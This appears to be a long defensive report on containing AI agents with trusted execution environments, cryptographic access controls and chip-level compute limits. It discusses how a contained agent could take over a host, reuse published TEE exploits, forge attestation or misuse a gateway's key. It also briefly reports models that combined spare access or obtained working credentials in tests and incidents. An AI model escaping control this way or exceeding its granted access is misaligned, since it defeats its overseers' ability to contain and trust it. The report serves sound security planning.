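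AI has assisted at least one successful search for flaws. Swidowski and colleagues used Google's Gemini model for analysis and NotebookLM, an AI document tool, to navigate Intel's specifications. Two conventional code-analysis programs had found little. The reviewers were specialists who had Intel's source code, its guidance and a machine for testing, so the review doesn't show that a model could have found the five flaws alone. It is unclear whether the researchers behind the seven attacks in the table used AI.

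The mid-2025 review used models much weaker at hacking than today's. Newer models also have a lot of code to search. Version 1.5 of Intel's protective software added 34,862 lines to version 1.0, in a programming language that doesn't prevent memory errors.

AMD's security processor is harder to study because much of its design is secret. Shen and Qin still built their attack from a flaw that AMD had mentioned briefly in 2021, without technical details. They say nobody had published a way to exploit it before. Much of their work was reverse engineering, or working out how firmware behaves without its source code. If models make that faster, attackers could use other old security notices as starting points.

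An agent in control of an unpatched host may not need to discover an attack itself, because it could try to reuse published work. Shen and Qin published the code for their whole attack, and Mior and DDRop also released materials.

An agent would still have to take control of the host first, which makes a TEE a valuable second barrier. But although a second barrier lowers the combined risk, it can also make that risk grow proportionally faster. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of taking over the host in a year and then a 20% chance of breaking the TEE, giving it a 0.4% chance of getting the key. If better models raise the first two figures to 8% and 60%, the chance of getting the key rises to 4.8%. That is a twelvefold increase, compared with a fourfold increase in the risk of losing the host. These numbers are invented, but the pattern would hold whenever both barriers weaken together.

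The claim of slow decline therefore looks too optimistic for TEEs when a model has taken over the host. Researchers kept finding new ways to break into TEEs throughout the period, most of which did not require physical access. Nobody has published a test of successive models against the same TEE, so the rate of decline is unknown. A TEE that fails this way is still usually no worse than having none, since an ordinary VM's security already depends on its host.

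### Why repairs are slow and decline comes in steps

A chip's encryption engine is part of the silicon, so fixing some flaws requires a new chip. The TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks exploit the way current server processors encrypt memory. Sakurai notes in *TEE Anchor* (2026) that an older Intel design for personal computers resisted such attacks, but Intel dropped it partly because it hurt performance. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic as of 2026.

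Manufacturers may also choose not to fix physical weaknesses. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP was never meant to stop physical attacks. But AMD did issue fixes for another attack that required physical access, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes them as an extra layer of defence. A buyer worried about theft should ask about each physical attack separately.

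Firmware can be repaired on existing machines, but that takes months too. Google's reviewers found the Intel flaws between April and September 2025, and Intel set public disclosure for February 2026. Each cloud provider needed several months to test the update, because a faulty one could disrupt every confidential VM on a machine. Customers also had to change which versions their systems accepted, or the update could have locked out their legitimate software.

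AMD also took months to issue all its fixes for Fabricked. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) dates the fix for its newest server chips to 26 November 2025, with fixes for embedded chips following from January 2026. The researchers disclosed the flaw in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The newest server chips had been on sale since October 2024, so if the flaw was there from the start, anyone who knew about it had more than 13 months to use it before the fix. Some machines will have stayed vulnerable for longer because AMD's fixes reach customers through server makers.

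Protection therefore tends to fall in steps. A TEE may hold against every known attack for a year, fail completely when someone finds a flaw, and recover once the machine receives the fix. As with a sandbox, a clean record doesn't predict the next failure, so a buyer should track new flaws in the same chip family and the access each one requires.

Attestation makes recovery easier to enforce. AMD's notice on Fabricked lists the minimum firmware versions that contain the fix, and a key store can refuse any machine that reports an older one. The Milan attack undermines this defence on that generation of chips, because someone who has extracted a chip's root seed can sign a report for any version. If the firm's threat model includes a hostile host, its key store should refuse Milan chips altogether until AMD shows that it has closed that route.

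### Endorsement by the data centre and other remedies

Attestation normally shows what a machine is running but not where it is. A thief could buy a genuine server, attack it physically in a private workshop, and still get reports that look valid. One proposed remedy is for the data centre to endorse its own machines, so that customers can reject all others.

Rezabek and colleagues combine the processor's attestation report with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security component that the cloud provider has certified, and check that both describe the same machine. Their method assumes that the provider won't physically attack its own servers, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. They built a working version for Intel chips on Google's cloud, but AMD's reports lack some of the measurements the method needs.

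Sakurai's design leaves out the second component. Every chip has a unique identifier, so the data centre signs a certificate for each chip it owns. A customer then compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the attestation evidence. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines, while Rezabek's group reported 300–550 milliseconds for reading a Trusted Platform Module. AMD and Intel have their own endorsement schemes, but AMD's is mainly for cloud providers, and each scheme works only with its maker's chips.

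Endorsement helps against a thief with a private server, but not against an insider at the data centre or hardware that someone tampered with before delivery. It is also a weak defence against a contained model, because an agent that takes over a host in an approved data centre is using an approved chip.

The software firm could get more from endorsement by keeping a much shorter list of accepted chips. If it runs the gateway and the agent on separate physical machines, its key store can accept only the gateway's chip. The key store would then reject a forged report from the agent's machine because it would carry the wrong identifier. The agent would have to take over the gateway's host as well, or trick the gateway into misusing the key.

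To help protect the gateway's host, Swidowski and colleagues recommend letting operators switch off unused features for a whole machine and having the attestation report confirm it. They also recommend a programming language that prevents most memory errors, which they say would have eliminated several of the flaws they found. A buyer can't make those changes to Intel's software but can ask which features the host has enabled. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD* (2026) quotes one of the flaw's discoverers, who suggests temporarily turning off hyperthreading on AMD machines that need especially strong protection. Hyperthreading lets two streams of work share a processor core, so turning it off usually slows the machine somewhat, but a gateway that only adds keys to requests has little need of the extra speed.

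## Cryptographic access controls

Attestation helps the software firm decide which machines may have the secret key. This is worthwhile only if the cryptography prevents anyone without the key from doing what the key allows.

A developer can store a model's weights encrypted so that a thief who copies the file can't use it. The usual tool is AES, a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. But the developer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to keep them secret while it runs.

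A signed permission can let an agent do something specific for a short time. The firm's login service might give the coding agent permission to read from the package server until 14:15. The service signs the permission with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the agent changes 14:15 to 23:59, the check fails.

The login service could keep its private key in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request but never releases the key. An agent that took over the service could get permissions signed while it stayed in control, but it couldn't copy the key and use it elsewhere. For rare and dangerous actions, such as decrypting a full copy of the weights, a developer can split a key among five people so that at least three of them must cooperate to use it.

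The strength of each of these controls depends on the mathematical problem that an attacker without the key would have to solve, the software or hardware that does the calculations, and custody, meaning who or what holds the key and decides when to use it. A failure in any one of these three layers can defeat the control.

### Faster guessing and better methods

A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried 10^18 of them a second would need about 10^13 years to try them all, several hundred times the age of the universe. A machine a billion times faster would still need about 10,000 years. The defender could cancel out that speed-up by adding 30 bits to the key, since 2^30 is roughly a billion.

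A better method of attack can do much more damage. If someone found a way to halve the key's effective length, the original machine could try all 2^64 remaining possibilities in 18 seconds. The mathematical layer is therefore most likely to fail suddenly, with no earlier decline for the firm to measure.

### What AI has done to the mathematics

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, meaning one designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. The attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key for HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers then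 withdrew it from the US standards process, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026).

Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its larger keys remain impractical to attack. In Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that the model found the attack by using known tools more thoroughly, without any fundamentally new mathematics. That is more worrying than the attack itself, because other schemes may have weaknesses that nobody has had the time to look for.

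The same model also sped up the best attack on a weakened form of AES by a factor of 200 to 800. The weakened form repeats its scrambling step 7 times, compared with at least 10 in real AES. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which no real system could do. But progress has been fast. Anthropic says that models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers only a year earlier.

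In October, Anthropic and OpenAI both disproved the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which held that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler proof followed within a month. Researchers in Bochum used the result to attack elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the web. Its keys are safe because it is easy to calculate a public key from a private one and very hard to do the reverse. For P-256, a widely used curve with 256-bit keys, ecdlp.live's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?* reports that the standard attack takes 2^128 operations.

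Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a Slovak-language report, gives the running time of the Bochum method for a b-bit curve. It amounts to

2^(c × b / (log b)^(1/4)),

where c is an unknown constant. With b = 256 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent is about 152 × c. If c is 1, the new attack needs 2^152 operations and is slower than the old one. If c is ½, it needs about 2^76, and a machine doing 10^18 operations a second would finish in about a day. The formula describes how the cost grows for ever larger keys, so it can't tell the firm whether its own keys are safe. Root.cz notes that nobody has publicly recovered a private key this way.

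Anthropic's lattice results, published on 30 November, caused more alarm but are less of a threat. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and two of the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about them. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of leading cryptographers, concludes that the new attack falls far short of breaking either standard. The attack needs a large quantum computer, and even 2^1000 operations, a number far larger than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe, would be far too few to break the smallest keys in the standards.

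The result does weaken one argument for those standards, which use lattices with extra algebraic structure to save space and time. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) quoted the official security analysis of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, as stating that the best known attacks did not use this structure. The best attacks at real key sizes still don't, but Anthropic's algorithm does. thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes Anthropic as saying it has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones.

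| AI result in 2026 | Known effect | Does it weaken a scheme in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | Halves its key strength | No, nobody had deployed HAWK |
| Attack on 7-round AES | Speeds up an attack that nobody can carry out | No, real AES has at least 10 rounds |
| Refutation of the exponential time hypothesis | Leads to new attacks on elliptic curves and structured lattices | Unclear, because the cost at real key sizes is unknown |
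| Quantum algorithm for structured lattices | Lowers long-term confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Not at real key sizes |
| Faster multiplication of whole numbers | Makes some very large calculations slightly quicker | No practical effect known |
| Jacobian and unit distance conjectures | Settle questions in algebra and geometry | No |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't break anything either. It concerns how prime numbers are distributed, while RSA, the other main public-key system on the web, relies on the difficulty of finding the two primes behind a particular number. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) makes the general point that weakening a mathematical assumption doesn't necessarily break a scheme built on it.

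### The December disclosures

The most important findings are still secret. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the schemes, but they said the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public.

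US agencies had referred to the discoveries three days earlier. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of classified systems to find and remove several encryption methods, but did not say that anyone had broken them. The NSA's list includes 256-bit elliptic curves, such as P-256, but leaves out RSA and the larger curve P-384. Valsorda (2026) infers from the list in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.

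That evidence is indirect, and other well-placed people read the situation differently. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, though cryptographers use that word for attacks that may be far from practical. The government or the labs had briefed Cloudflare, and its chief executive advised people to assume that RSA is affected too. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

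If Valsorda is right, signed permissions are at risk. An attacker who could calculate the login service's private key from its public key could sign any permission, and the firm's other systems would accept it. The attack may be too expensive for most people, but Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* assumes that well-resourced states could now break at least one widely used public-key scheme. That matters for a state-backed thief, but probably not yet for a coding agent with a few hundred dollars of computing.

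Encryption and signatures need different responses. A thief can copy encrypted weights now and decrypt them once a method exists, so replacing the encryption later won't protect that copy. A forged permission works only while the firm's systems still accept the old signature scheme, so the firm can prevent these forgeries by replacing the scheme before attackers can forge signatures. It has to do so on every system, because an attacker needs only one that still accepts the old signatures.

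For connections, Valsorda recommends a hybrid that combines ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method, so an attacker would have to break both. For signatures, he recommends ML-DSA, with 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a stopgap. CIRG advises designing systems so that operators can replace any scheme quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027. A buyer should ask a vendor how long the same migration would take and whether it would need new hardware.

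### Why some ciphers should last longer

Green expects symmetric ciphers such as AES to hold up better than public-key schemes. Designers can make a symmetric cipher as messy as they like, but a public-key scheme needs a neat mathematical structure with a hidden shortcut for whoever has the private key, and an attacker may find another. Crypto Valley Journal's *Ethereum researcher warns AI could break crypto encryption* reports a similar argument from Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, who contrasts the rich structure of elliptic curves with the minimal structure of hash functions.

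The evidence so far fits this, since Anthropic's results against AES are much weaker than those against HAWK. But a product that encrypts weights with AES may still use a public-key scheme to deliver the AES key. A thief who recorded that delivery could attack the weaker public-key scheme without having to break AES. The firm should ask how the product delivers its keys as well as how it encrypts the weights.

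Failed attacks by strong models could also make some schemes more trustworthy. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) quotes the MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who thinks people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography for this reason. CIRG is somewhat reassured that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices. But how reassuring this is depends on how much effort went into the search, so CIRG wants labs to publish their failed attacks and the effort spent on them. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, is less hopeful about cryptography as a whole. He told AFP that "it would be a miracle" if all of it survived AI unscathed, according to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*.

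### Software before mathematics

Claude Mythos Preview found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries before it found flaws in the algorithms. We would expect that order, because finding a programming error doesn't require solving a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, though the error may affect only one product. An expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* says that attackers very rarely attack even bad cryptography and target the implementation instead.

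An implementation can also leak a key even when its output is correct. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) compares this to a keypad whose four worn buttons reveal the digits of the code. In software, the time a calculation takes might give clues about the key.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary program running on a shared Nvidia GPU could read another program's memory. The attack recovered a language model's weights, as well as secret keys from Nvidia's own post-quantum cryptography library. The mathematics behind those keys was sound, and stronger mathematics would not have stopped the attack. The attack also gave the program full control of the host computer.

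The demonstration used a workstation GPU with memory error correction off, and the largest AI data centres mostly use GPUs with a different kind of memory. But Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out such workstation GPUs with error correction off by default, probably because turning it on can slow the GPU by up to 10%. If the software firm rents a GPU for an open-weight model, it should ask whether error correction is on and keep its keys on another machine.

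Formal proofs can rule out some implementation errors, and Mozilla uses formally verified versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA in Firefox. But a proof about a program wouldn't stop an attack on the memory the program runs in.

### Methods that need no unproved assumption

Nobody has proved that AES, RSA or ML-KEM is hard to break. People trust them because many attempts have failed. A few methods, called information-theoretically secure, are safe however clever the attacker is, because the attacker doesn't have enough information to find the answer.

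The simplest unbreakable cipher is the one-time pad. Suppose the message is the digit 7 and the pad, a random digit known only to the sender and receiver, is 5. The sender adds them to get 12, drops the ten and sends 2. Even a superintelligent attacker with unlimited computing power would learn nothing about the message by intercepting the 2, because every digit from 0 to 9 was equally likely to produce a 2.

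The proof holds only if the pad is truly random, as long as the message, and never reused. A developer would need a terabyte of pad to encrypt a terabyte of weights, and would have to guard the pad as carefully as the unencrypted weights. The pad also doesn't prevent tampering. Someone who changes the 2 to a 3 changes the decrypted message from 7 to 8 without knowing either number.

Shamir's secret sharing, published in 1979, is more useful for containment because it can split a key among several people. Suppose the key is 42 and any two of five people should be able to recover it. The firm picks a random slope, say 17, and gives each person one point on the line 42 + 17x. The first gets 59, the second 76 and the third 93. The first and third can work out that the line rises by 34 over two steps, so its slope is 17 and its starting point is 42. One person alone can't recover the key, because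 a line through a single point can start anywhere. Real versions use remainders after division by a prime number, so that the size of a share reveals nothing about the key. They use a curve instead of a line when three or more people must cooperate.

The mathematics can't fail here, but the other two layers can. To use the key, the holders normally combine their shares on one machine, which then has the whole key in its memory. They can instead produce a signature without assembling the key, but that signature is only as strong as the scheme behind it. The holders could also approve a request they haven't read properly, or one that a persuasive model has written for them. Neither method can replace digital signatures for the coding agent's permissions, because many separate systems have to check those permissions without sharing a secret with the login service.

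### When the permission is valid

Cryptographic access controls, however strong, stop only those without permission. An agent with a valid permission doesn't need to break the cryptography. If the coding agent is allowed to delete files in the firm's cloud account, the cloud provider will verify the signature on its request and delete them.

Keeping the secret key in a gateway gives limited protection, because the agent can still use the key through the gateway. If the gateway adds the key to any request for the cloud account, the agent can do almost everything it could do with the key itself. The gateway should accept only the few kinds of request the job needs, and the key should grant only the permissions those requests require.

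Short-lived permissions help against theft. A stolen permission that lasts 15 minutes gives a thief 1/8,640 of the time that a 90-day one would. Short lifetimes do less to restrain the agent that was issued the permission, since it can do a lot in 15 minutes. If the login service renews permissions automatically, the limit may never interrupt the agent. A better design would renew a permission only if the task is still open and no monitor has raised an alarm.

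The same excess permissions become more dangerous as models become more capable. A stronger agent may notice access that a weaker one might miss, such as the ability to read a neighbouring project's files, and work out how to combine it with something else. One model did this on the copy of AISI's research platform, and OpenAI's models obtained working credentials in the July 2026 incident.

More capable models will therefore probably defeat the custody layer first, then software, then mathematics. Misusing a permission requires no discovery, while the attack on HAWK cost about $100,000 and used a model that few people could access. But the mathematics may follow soon after, since Anthropic's model went from finding programming errors to finding flaws in algorithms within months. A flaw in a scheme's mathematics can affect every product that uses the scheme.

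The firm should deal with permissions now, without waiting to learn which schemes the labs have weakened. It can list everything the coding agent can do, including through the gateway, and remove whatever it hasn't needed in the past month. The firm should repeat this before giving the same permissions to a stronger model.

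## Limits built into chips and computing power

After trimming the coding agent's permissions, the software firm can also limit how much computing the agent uses. The simplest limit is a token or spending budget, which most firms can set today. More ambitious limits would be built into the chips, so that they also apply to someone who has stolen a model or to a developer who ignores the rules.

### Caps and licences

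A token limit on each job restrains an agent, since the best models completed much longer tasks in AISI's hacking tests when they could use more tokens. If a normal job takes the coding agent 3 million tokens, stopping it at 5 million gives the firm some protection against a long search for a way to escape.

Governments could also cap the amount of computation used in training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) analyses an international agreement that would ban training runs above a set number of operations. To enforce it, states would move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development.

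Inspectors could enforce such a cap using ordinary chips, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that enforce it themselves. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out, a device the paper calls a flexHEG. The second processor could count the chip's operations, sign the total and combine it with totals from other chips. A developer could then prove that a model took less than a certain amount of computing without revealing the exact figure. The processor could also block computation past a limit. If anyone opened the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

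The same device could require a licence. It might block the chip unless the chip received a firmware update every three months, or allow large jobs only with an unexpired licence. The chip would stop working when its licence ran out, even if a thief disconnected it from the network, which would defeat a remote off switch.

None of this is on sale. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but in April 2025 they thought the physical security and the verification methods could take several years. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists the enclosure and the second processor as future projects. Nobody seems to have announced a complete device since. An early version might use the network card as the second processor for a whole server and rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical security.

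### Location checks, chip links and shutdown

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a chip can prove roughly where it is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip signs its reply with a key that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. But someone who extracted the key could answer from a machine closer to the server, so the check depends on how well the chip protects its key. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

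Nvidia already ships location software called Fleet Intelligence. It estimates a GPU's location partly from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Customers install it themselves, and Nvidia describes it as read-only, so it can report on a GPU but can't stop it. It can cryptographically confirm that a GPU is genuine and unaltered only on the two newest generations, which exclude the H100 and H200.

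On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the US, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software currently monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for refusing.

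Limits on the links between chips would target large training runs, which need thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. In a "fixed set" design, each chip could exchange data at high speed only with certain other chips, which would leave small jobs unaffected. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing this idea and offline licences without waiting for flexHEGs. Nvidia has sold chips with slower links to comply with US export rules, but these make a large cluster less efficient without capping its size.

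Operators of any data centre can already shut down a job or cut the power by hand. Barnett describes an extreme version in which states switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Remote shutdown built into the chip is only a proposal, and Nvidia opposes it.

| Mechanism | Available now | Demonstrated | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute caps | Token, spending and time limits in software | – | Caps that the chip enforces |
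| Renewed licences | – | – | Chips that stop when a licence expires |
| Location verification | Nvidia's customer-installed software | Signed replies timed by trusted servers | A legal requirement for exported chips |
| Limits on chip links | Chips with slower links | – | Chips that work only in fixed sets |
| Shutdown | Stopping jobs or cutting power by hand | – | Remote shutdown, and chips that disable themselves after tampering |

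### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, and that the last lawmaker who had to approve this did so on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

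Software like Nvidia's might be enough to comply, given the choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring. An industry group that includes Nvidia previously called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but that objection is weaker now that Nvidia requires it from some customers. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the version that a House committee passed in March would also require chipmakers to report credible signs of diversion and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards. These provisions would help the government find a diverted chip but wouldn't disable it.

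Checking a chip's location doesn't identify who is using it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* describes how Chinese developers can rent restricted chips in foreign data centres and send their data there. The chips would pass every location check. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this in November. The Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department authority over such rentals, has passed the House but not the Senate.

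### Breaking the mechanism

Someone can defeat a chip limit by breaking it or avoiding it. FlexHEGs would depend on firmware and secret keys, as trusted execution environments do, so models that are better at finding flaws would probably weaken them too. Physical tampering, however, requires a person with access to the chip.

Smuggling is the most common failure so far and takes no technical skill. A shell company legally imports chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips reaching China in three months of 2025. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* quotes a US senator's office as saying at least eight Chinese networks have made deals worth over $100 million each.

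People don't need a better AI model to smuggle chips, so chip controls may lose effectiveness slowly as models improve, even though they already fail often. Tracking could reduce those failures for new chips, but it would help less with chips already smuggled, since many have no formal record.

Barnett rates how hard each kind of failure would be to reverse. If someone defeated the monitoring, governments could recover, for example by using more intrusive inspections. Tracking down widely scattered chips would be difficult. Progress in algorithms would be almost impossible to undo, because researchers would still know the better methods.

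### A cap that still works but means less

Even a perfectly enforced cap on operations can become ineffective, because developers need less computing each year to reach the same ability. If the computing needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a fixed cap allows abilities that would originally have required g^t times the cap. With a threefold yearly fall, that is nine times the cap after two years.

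The estimate that training becomes three times as efficient each year may be too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, including the later stages that teach models to reason. On that estimate, a developer could stay under a fixed cap on computing power and train a model that would have needed 100 times as much computing power two years earlier. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a review published in October 2026, still relies on older estimates of about threefold.

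The table shows how much the choice matters. The last column assumes that a model originally took 10,000 GPUs to train, the lower of two figures Barnett gives for a leading model, and that the GPU type and training time stay the same.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | What a fixed cap permits after two years | Time until one GPU is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold (models from 2012 to 2023) | 7 times as much | 9.3 years |
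| 6-fold (a 2025 estimate) | 36 times | 5.1 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 100 times | 4 years |
| 60-fold (a high estimate from MIRI) | 3,600 times | 2.3 years |

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the 6-fold figure for modern models. The highest figure, which measures how quickly others catch up with an ability that some model already has, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, whose author personally expects about 20-fold. This catch-up rate is the relevant one for a cap meant to keep a known danger from spreading.

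All these numbers are uncertain. Ho's 80% range runs from twofold to 50-fold, so the two-year figure could be from 4 to 2,500. Developers often don't publish how much computing they used, and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a trend. Ho also reports a criticism that one of his earlier papers treated every lab's methods as equally good. Correcting that assumption could make growth up to nine times slower. The open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much computing to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a standard knowledge test. Ho's simpler calculation from such models gives a lower estimate, a fall of two- to fivefold a year.

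A cap would still slow progress while it lasted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Multiplied by Epoch AI's tenfold a year, this means the leading models' effective computing grows 50-fold a year, or 2,500-fold in two years. A cap at today's level would reduce the two-year growth to 100-fold.

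### Whether small runs benefit as much as large ones

Some of the measured progress may not help a developer who stays under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch from an older network design to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. In an experiment Ho describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most improvements work this way, developers under a cap would miss much of the benefit.

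*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough computing power to use them. In that case, capability eventually stops rising if computing power is capped. The paper notes that developers under such a cap might look for algorithms that work well in small runs.

The evidence for this reassuring possibility is thin. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23, while the largest real runs now exceed 10^26. The paper also leaves out better training data, which Ho thinks explains much of the recent progress. Small developers can benefit from better data too, including text written by a larger model. Training on a larger model's output, called distillation, let the early model DistilBERT keep 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the computing. A cap that counted only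 the smaller model's training would leave out the larger model's contribution.

The software firm's spending limit becomes less restrictive in a similar way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites estimates that, at least for open-weight models, the price of a fixed score on several benchmarks falls about 1.3-fold a year through better hardware and threefold through better algorithms. At the combined rate of 3.9-fold a year, a $500 budget would buy after two years what once cost about $7,600. The firm should therefore reset the budget to what normal jobs need whenever it changes models.

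### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also avoid monitoring by dividing a training run among clusters that are each too small to be monitored. If a rule exempted clusters of up to 16 GPUs, a run that needs 10,000 GPUs would have to use 625 exempt clusters, which would be hard to coordinate and hide. If better algorithms cut the number of GPUs needed tenfold a year, the same run would need only 7 clusters after two years. Such improvements make it easier to spread out a run even if the methods for connecting distant sites don't improve.

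Barnett considers distributed training one of the main ways around a cap, but doesn't measure how much efficiency a developer loses by using many sites. Governments could respond by limiting the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, since large models need a lot of it, or by lowering the permitted cluster size. A lower size limit would require them to monitor more ordinary owners. Internet providers could look for the traffic between sites, although a competent developer might disguise it.

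Running a model for longer can also make it more capable without extra training, and a training cap doesn't count that extra running time. Running a model long enough to make it dangerous may still require a large cluster, in which case existing monitoring could cover it.

### Objections and replies

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025) calls building shutdown features into chips "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's GPUs run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, so an attacker who took control of a shutdown feature could do great harm. Nvidia points to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

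The flexHEG design addresses part of Nvidia's objection. It would be open source, and Petrie and colleagues keep the circuit that responds to tampering separate so that nobody can trigger it remotely. They also list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible rules, which might protect a hospital's scanner. But expiring licences would still create a central weakness, because anyone who stole the signing key could issue their own licences, and anyone who blocked renewals for long enough could stop many chips. The objection is therefore strong against licences and remote shutdown, but much weaker against location checks that can't disable anything.

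Governments might abuse these controls to punish rivals or critics. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule. A device that only verifies claims and can't block anything would give governments less power, but it couldn't stop a thief willing to break the rules openly.

Monitoring could also expose a company's research or customers. FlexHEGs would in theory report only a conclusion, such as whether a run stayed under its limit. Fleet Intelligence's code is public and customers can inspect the data it sends, but location data can still be sensitive. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive this data from every customer, which protects privacy but makes enforcement harder.

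The fear of lost sales has some basis. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that in 2025 China's internet regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in Nvidia's H20 chips. Nvidia denied there was one. But Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, so it has less to lose there. Elsewhere, tracking could help sales. A reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that the new US export rules were another hurdle, but his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval.

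### Which attackers these limits restrain

Hardware limits are best suited to restraining a developer or state that wants to train a powerful new model, because training one still takes thousands of chips. They could also make it harder for an escaped model to train a successor or run many copies.

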